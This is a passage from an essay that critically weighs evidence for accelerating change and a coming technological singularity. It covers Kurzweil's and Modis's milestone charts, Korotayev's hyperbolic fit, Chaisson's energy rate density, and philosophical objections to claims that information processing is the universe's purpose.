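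The notes describe the scheme as a caricature, so Smart may not have meant the dates to be taken strictly. But the regular shrinking is the only reason the list gives to expect a singularity in the middle of this century rather than several centuries later.

### Kurzweil's countdown

In his "Countdown to Singularity" charts, Kurzweil plotted events without imposing a rule on their dates. Each dot is an event, with its horizontal position showing how long ago it happened and its vertical position showing how many years passed before the next one. On two of the charts, both scales are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal ratios, and the dots lie close to a straight line.

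Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, tried to trace the sources of the events in Kurzweil's charts. He could not find the source of one chart. Another, which Kurzweil labelled "Canonical Milestones", uses dates collected by Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster in Geneva.

Modis took his milestones from lists by various scientists and assumed that all of them were equally important. He defined a milestone's importance as the amount of change it brings multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If all milestones are equally important, one that is followed by the next in half the time must have brought twice as much change. The growth of complexity in his graph therefore follows from this assumption and the spacing of the events, without any separate measurement of complexity.

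In a comment on Eric Chaisson's *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities* (2012), Modis acknowledged that his data may depend on subjective judgment. He also drew nearly the opposite conclusion from Kurzweil's. He thought that complexity follows an S-curve and that we are at about the middle of it, so change will slow down. In 2002 he had inferred that the universe is roughly halfway through its life. His list is weak evidence for that claim because it consists mostly of events on one planet, and astronomers expect the smallest stars to shine for trillions of years.

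### Exponential or hyperbolic growth

Korotayev used the same milestones but plotted the *rate* of change, which is one divided by the number of years to the next event. He found that this formula fits them very well:

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

where t is the year. Around 1829 it gives about one great change per century, and around the year 29 about one per thousand years. Two billion years ago there would have been about one per billion years.

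This is hyperbolic growth, whereas Kurzweil calls the acceleration exponential. A quantity that grows exponentially doubles in a fixed time and never becomes infinite. Under hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so the rate becomes infinite on a particular date, here 2029. Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, finds that the hyperbola accounts for 99.9 per cent of the variation in the data and the best exponential curve for about 28 per cent. Korotayev finds it odd that Kurzweil drew a hyperbola to explain what mathematicians mean by a singularity, a few pages after his own chart, without noticing that the two had the same shape.

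Korotayev is right about the mathematics, but the close fit is less surprising than it looks. Suppose we choose events that are each half as old as the one before (16, 8, 4, 2 billion years, and so on). The gap after each event is then half its age, so the rate of events is 2 divided by the age, which is almost exactly Korotayev's formula. Twenty-eight halvings reduce ten billion years to about 37 years.

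The halving need not be regular. If each event is between 30 and 70 per cent as old as the one before, the rate stays within a factor of about 1.7 of a hyperbola, a difference that is hardly visible on a chart whose scale covers a factor of several hundred million. Such a list would typically still fit a hyperbola to better than 99 per cent. Korotayev's result therefore means that the chosen events are spread fairly evenly over a logarithmic scale of time.

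The apparent acceleration in lists of historical events could be a fact about the universe or about the people who write the lists. A history of the world may spend as many pages on the last century as on the thousand years before it, because readers care more about recent events and more records of them survive. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested in 2006 that the acceleration may reflect how people allocate memory to the past. If so, a scholar in 1500 could have made a similar list and predicted a singularity soon afterward.

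Korotayev can reply that the physicist Alexander Panov compiled another list in Moscow at about the same time as Modis, from different sources and without knowing of his work. Panov's list runs from the origin of life to the information revolution, and fits a hyperbola that becomes infinite in 2027. Modis's personal taste is therefore unlikely to explain the pattern, though both men could still have shared a bias with the writers they relied on.

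The second reply is better because it uses population figures, which nobody selected as milestones. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues found that world population had followed a hyperbola for about two thousand years, and calculated that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. In the equations that Korotayev (2022) compares, Panov's rate is proportional to 1/(2027 − t)^1.01 and population to 1/(2027 − t)^0.99.

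Estimates of ancient populations are rough, but the acceleration was real, plausibly because more people have more ideas and better technology feeds more people. However, *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* points out that population stopped following the hyperbola in the 1960s. Von Foerster's formula gives about 27 billion people for 2020, but the actual population was about 7.8 billion.

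Korotayev expects something similar for the pace of change in general. He sees no reason to expect technology to speed up by many orders of magnitude around 2029, and thinks the date is more likely to be an inflection point, after which global evolution gradually slows. A researcher interviewed in Technology Networks' *Have Technological Advances Peaked* dates the singularity in this sense to 2018. The researcher also predicts a new wave of acceleration from 2030, with another singularity around 2106, give or take 20 to 30 years.

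We can't tell from the hyperbola alone which of these predictions to believe. No real quantity becomes infinite, so growth has to depart from the curve eventually, but it could slow down, level off at a very high rate or collapse. Korotayev's expectation relies on the comparison with population. That comparison is reasonable as long as people do the inventing, but it would fail if machines took over research, because people can build machines much faster than they can raise children. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is about this case, and no list of past events shows whether it will occur.

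The formula is also hard to check against the present. It implies four or five changes on the scale of the Industrial Revolution between 2000 and the end of 2025. One person might count the smartphone, gene editing and language models, while another might count nothing since 2000. The formula doesn't help settle this disagreement, because it depends on someone first deciding which changes count.

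### False patterns and real growth

Guliciuc (2018), in *Pareidolic and Uncomplex Technological Singularity*, offers a psychological explanation of such trends. He calls Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns a case of *apophenia*, the tendency to see meaningful connections between unrelated things. He thinks the technological singularity is a case of *pareidolia*, the tendency to see a familiar object in a vague shape, such as a face in a cloud. The familiar object here is the human mind, which believers expect to find in future machines.

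Guliciuc's main evidence is that Kurzweil combined different kinds of processes into one curve. He agrees with the physicist Richard Jones that "technology" isn't a single thing with a single speed, since at any time some technologies advance quickly while others stand still or go backwards. Guliciuc suggests that the history would be better represented as a series of jumps, each followed by a plateau. He also accuses Kurzweil of manipulating the data to fit his expectations.

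Guliciuc's article includes some of his reviewers' objections. One reviewer denied that exponential growth is a false pattern in random data. A reviewer also argued that people can criticize the selection of technologies but can't deny that change is accelerating within the selected set. Guliciuc replied by asking who chooses the set, and whether findings about it apply to every technology, let alone to the universe.

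The reviewers are right about individual technologies. In a 2003 talk, Smart gave the good example of the chemist Richard Dickerson, who noticed in 1977 that the number of known protein structures was growing regularly and worked out a formula for it. The formula predicted 12,066 structures by 27 March 2001, and the Protein Data Bank had 12,123, a difference of less than half a per cent after 24 years. Dickerson could count structures without judging how important each one was, and he made the forecast before the data existed. Such an accurate forecast is very unlikely to have come from an imagined pattern.

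But Guliciuc is right that this doesn't justify a curve for everything. Dickerson's formula was about protein structures, and its success isn't evidence of how fast cars or governments improve.

His diagnosis is weaker as an argument against the trend itself. People who are prone to seeing patterns sometimes see real ones, so explaining why someone would want to believe in a pattern doesn't show that it is false. He also counts the lack of agreement about accelerating change as a reason to call it apophenia, but disagreement shows only that the question is open. A better test would set the rule for choosing milestones in advance, have people who don't know its purpose apply it, fit a curve to the events before 1900, and check whether the curve predicts the later ones.

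### Measuring energy instead

Chaisson avoids milestones by measuring the flow of energy per gram in each system, which he calls *energy rate density*. Smart borrowed this measure for his argument about denser computing. The Sun gives off 4 × 10³³ ergs per second and has a mass of 2 × 10³³ grams, so its energy rate density is 2 ergs per second per gram. For a person who weighs 70 kilograms and eats 2,700 kilocalories a day, it is about 20,000 ergs per second per gram. The Sun's figure is lower because its output is spread over so much mass.

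The table gives some of Chaisson's values. The one for the chip comes from Smart's 2003 talk, where he credited Chaisson's earlier work.

| System | Ergs per second per gram |
|---|---|
| Milky Way | 0.1 |
| Sun | 2 |
| Plants with the most efficient photosynthesis | about 10,000 |
| Human body | about 20,000 |
| Human brain | about 150,000 |
| Laptop | about 280,000 |
| Human society | about 500,000 |
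| Car | about 1,000,000 |
| Boeing 747 | about 27,000,000 |
| Pentium chip | about 100,000,000,000 |

On the whole, systems that appeared later have higher values, and the values have risen faster and faster. This is better evidence for a trend than a list of milestones, because researchers who disagree about which historical events were important can still agree about how much energy a plant uses.

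The measure depends heavily on where one draws the boundary of a system. The value for the chip is more than 300,000 times the value for the laptop, presumably because it leaves out the battery, the screen and the case. It is also doubtful that the measure captures complexity, as Chaisson proposes. Modis praised the attempt but thought nobody would accept that riding a bicycle is ten times as complex as playing the violin. Chaisson's own figures make it only four times as complex, but the objection still holds. An electric kettle that weighs two kilograms when full and uses two kilowatts has a value of 10,000,000, far higher than that of the human brain.

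The measure also tracks information processing poorly among computers. Chaisson gives values of 64,000 for ENIAC, a room-sized computer from the 1940s, and 320,000 for the Cray-1, a supercomputer from the 1970s. The laptop's value is lower than the Cray-1's and only about four times ENIAC's, although ENIAC could do about 5,000 additions per second and a laptop can do billions.

Chaisson chose energy over information because he considers information too abstract, hard to define and even harder to measure, though he suspects, but can't prove, that it is another kind of energy. Because he measures energy, the rise he describes doesn't require the infopomorphic assumption. Anyone who thinks history can be understood only as the growth of information processing has to explain why a measure that leaves out information shows much the same acceleration.

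He agrees that a technological singularity is near, if that means a major step in evolution. But he thinks it will be no more or less significant than many earlier ones, such as the origin of life, the first multicellular organisms, and language. Energy rate density is rising in both people and machines, and faster in machines, but he says his data aren't reliable enough to show whether machines will replace us, merge with us or live beside us.

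This usefully corrects the idea that history has been leading up to us or our computers. But as Chaisson recognizes, it doesn't show that a singularity would be unimportant to people. An event can be ordinary by cosmic standards and still matter to the species it affects, as did the asteroid that killed most of the dinosaurs.

Chaisson sees no purpose or plan behind the growth of complexity, though he admits that he can't prove this and calls his statements on the subject "hardly more than squishy opinions". He and Smart look at much the same rising curve, but only Smart sees a purpose in it. To decide between them, we need to know what would count as a purpose.

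### Three meanings of "purpose"

Three kinds of purpose might be attributed to the universe, and each would require very different evidence. A clock shows the time because somebody made it to do so. A heart pumps blood because animals with better hearts left more offspring. A river merely flows downhill, and nobody would literally say that a river that dries up in a desert has failed at its job.

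| Meaning of "purpose" | What would support it for the universe | What an accelerating trend adds |
|---|---|---|
| A designer's aim | Evidence of a designer and of what the designer wanted | Very little |
| A function produced by selection | Earlier universes that had more offspring because they processed information | Very little |
| A tendency | The same outcome from many different starting points | Some support, if somebody measures the trend properly |

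Whitworth's calculated universe, in which an outside machine produces our world, could have a designer with a purpose. But even if we knew that someone had built the machine, we couldn't infer their purpose from the growth of information processing. A laptop gets warmer the harder it works, and a being who saw only the temperature might conclude that people build laptops to produce heat. Similarly, the programmer of our universe could have been interested in galaxies and produced life by accident.

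The tendency is the easiest of the three to support, but it doesn't prove a purpose. The increase of entropy is the best established tendency in physics, and if every tendency were a purpose, increasing entropy would be a purpose of the universe.

A rising curve may not even show a tendency towards complexity. In *Full House* (1996), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould compared the history of life to a drunkard who leaves a bar and staggers at random along a pavement between the bar's wall and a gutter. He has no preference for the gutter, but he can't walk through the wall, so he eventually falls into the gutter. Life similarly began about as simple as it could be, so it could spread only towards greater complexity. If a drunkard starts at the wall and each step is equally likely to go either way, he is on average about 8 steps from it after 100 steps and about 80 after 10,000.

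We can distinguish such spreading from a real drive towards complexity by looking at the simplest cases. If there were such a drive in all life, we would expect the simplest organisms to have become more complex too, but bacteria are still everywhere after more than three billion years. Similarly, most of the universe's ordinary matter is still thin gas. This is strong evidence against Smart's claim that information processing is a purpose of *all* physical structures, but weaker evidence against the claim that it is a purpose of the universe as a whole.

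Gould's drunkard's walk doesn't explain acceleration, though. A random walk takes a hundred times as long to get ten times as far, so it slows down, while technological change has sped up. Explaining that requires something like Kurzweil's mechanism, in which each invention helps to produce the next. This gives technology a direction for as long as the process continues, but the process depends only on inventors and their tools, and it would work the same way in a universe without any purpose.

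### A universe with ancestors

Smart defends purpose by arguing that if our universe descends from earlier ones by selection, the growth of intelligence could have a function in the same sense that a heart does.

This idea is coherent and doesn't require a designer, but it does require that universes reproduce and that some have had more offspring because they process more information. We know what hearts are for because we can compare many animals and see what happens when hearts fail. We can't do anything similar with universes because we can observe only one.

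An accelerating trend doesn't show that universes reproduce, because a universe that arose once, by chance, could have the same history. Even if universes reproduce, information processing might be only a by-product.

In his 2021 essay, Smart argued that development becomes more reliable as it proceeds, since far fewer things go wrong in an adult than in a newly fertilized egg. A reader answered that this might be survivorship bias, because embryos with serious defects die early and the adults we see are the ones without them. Smart replied that many defects don't kill an embryo, and that mature organisms have regulatory networks that keep them stable. He is probably right about organisms, because biologists can follow a group of embryos from the beginning and count the losses.

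Selection bias is harder to rule out for the history of the universe, because only beings that have evolved intelligence can plot a trend toward more information processing. If life on a million other planets never got beyond slime, no one there could record the lack of progress. For the same reason, our own existence tells us little about how lucky evolution was.

Other planets could therefore provide much better evidence than more milestones from our own. If astronomers found a hundred independent civilizations that had gone through similar stages, Smart would have good reason to call the stages predictable. This would not show that the universe has ancestors, but it would resemble what embryologists see when one egg after another develops into the same kind of animal. If astronomers found many old planets with life but none with technology, that would be evidence against him, unless he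 could explain the silence by saying that the civilizations had all turned inward.

### Bodies and persons

Some critics object less to the evidence for the purpose claim than to how it changes our view of ourselves. In *The Machine in the Ghost* (2023), the theologian Michael Burdett and the philosopher King-Ho Leung direct this objection at transhumanism, a movement that hopes to overcome human limitations with technology, and in particular at the proposal to copy a mind into a computer. They argue that anyone who thinks the copy would be the same person must think that a person is really information and that the body is only its container.

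Burdett and Leung compare this to Gnosticism, an ancient religious movement whose followers believed that divine sparks are trapped in the material world and long to escape. Transhumanists usually say they reject the supernatural, but in Burdett and Leung's view, they treat the realm of information as a kind of heaven, where people will be free from ageing and death, and physical existence loses its value by comparison.

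Burdett and Leung criticize transhumanism but defend a version of the idea that the world is made of information, which they take from the philosopher Luciano Floridi and relate to Thomas Aquinas. Aquinas thought that every material thing consists of matter and a form that makes it what it is, and that the soul is the form of the human body. Floridi holds that everything that exists is an informational entity and has some value of its own, though he doesn't think a spider's life is worth as much as a human one. On this view, the physical world is already full of meaning, and we don't need to leave it to find any. Burdett and Leung object that transhumanists strip information of the purposes it has in nature and treat it as raw material.

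Burdett and Leung would therefore agree with Smart that information has a purpose, but disagree about what it is. Smart thinks that "our destiny is density, and dematerialization", which they would see as a loss. The history of computing can't settle this disagreement, because both sides can accept every date and measurement in it.

Burdett and Leung's criticism is fair to people who speak of the body as a prison, but it is too broad. They say that all transhumanists hold some ontology of information because they all want to merge with technology. A person can want an artificial hip without despising the body or having any theory of what the world is made of. Even someone who hopes to survive as a computer program may simply prefer that to dying. If a belief leads people to undervalue their bodies, that is a reason to be careful with it, but not evidence that it is false.

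The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, makes a more practical objection. In his essay *One Half of a Manifesto* (2000), he gave the name "cybernetic totalism" to a set of beliefs he had met among his colleagues, including that patterns of information are the best way to understand reality, that people are no more than such patterns, and that subjective experience is at most a side effect. He also doubted that faster chips would bring a singularity, because software had not improved nearly as fast.

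In *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010), Lanier argued that information always leaves out part of the reality it represents, and that we do harm when we forget this. If officials equate test scores with education, teachers begin to teach to the test. He also warned that a computer may seem intelligent either because it has improved or because we have lowered our standards to make it look good.

Lanier's examples give us a non-religious reason to be wary of the purpose claim. A government that believed people exist to process information would have a reason to value the parts of life it can record and neglect the rest, such as the pleasure of a walk that nobody tracks. The process claim alone wouldn't give it that reason, since a person's brain could compute constantly without the person mattering only as a computer.

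The purpose claim doesn't strictly imply it either. Natural selection has given people bodies that are good at producing children, a clear case of a function without a designer, but someone who decides not to have children isn't making a mistake about biology. Similarly, if selection among universes had given ours the function of producing ever more powerful computers, we would still have to decide whether to build them.
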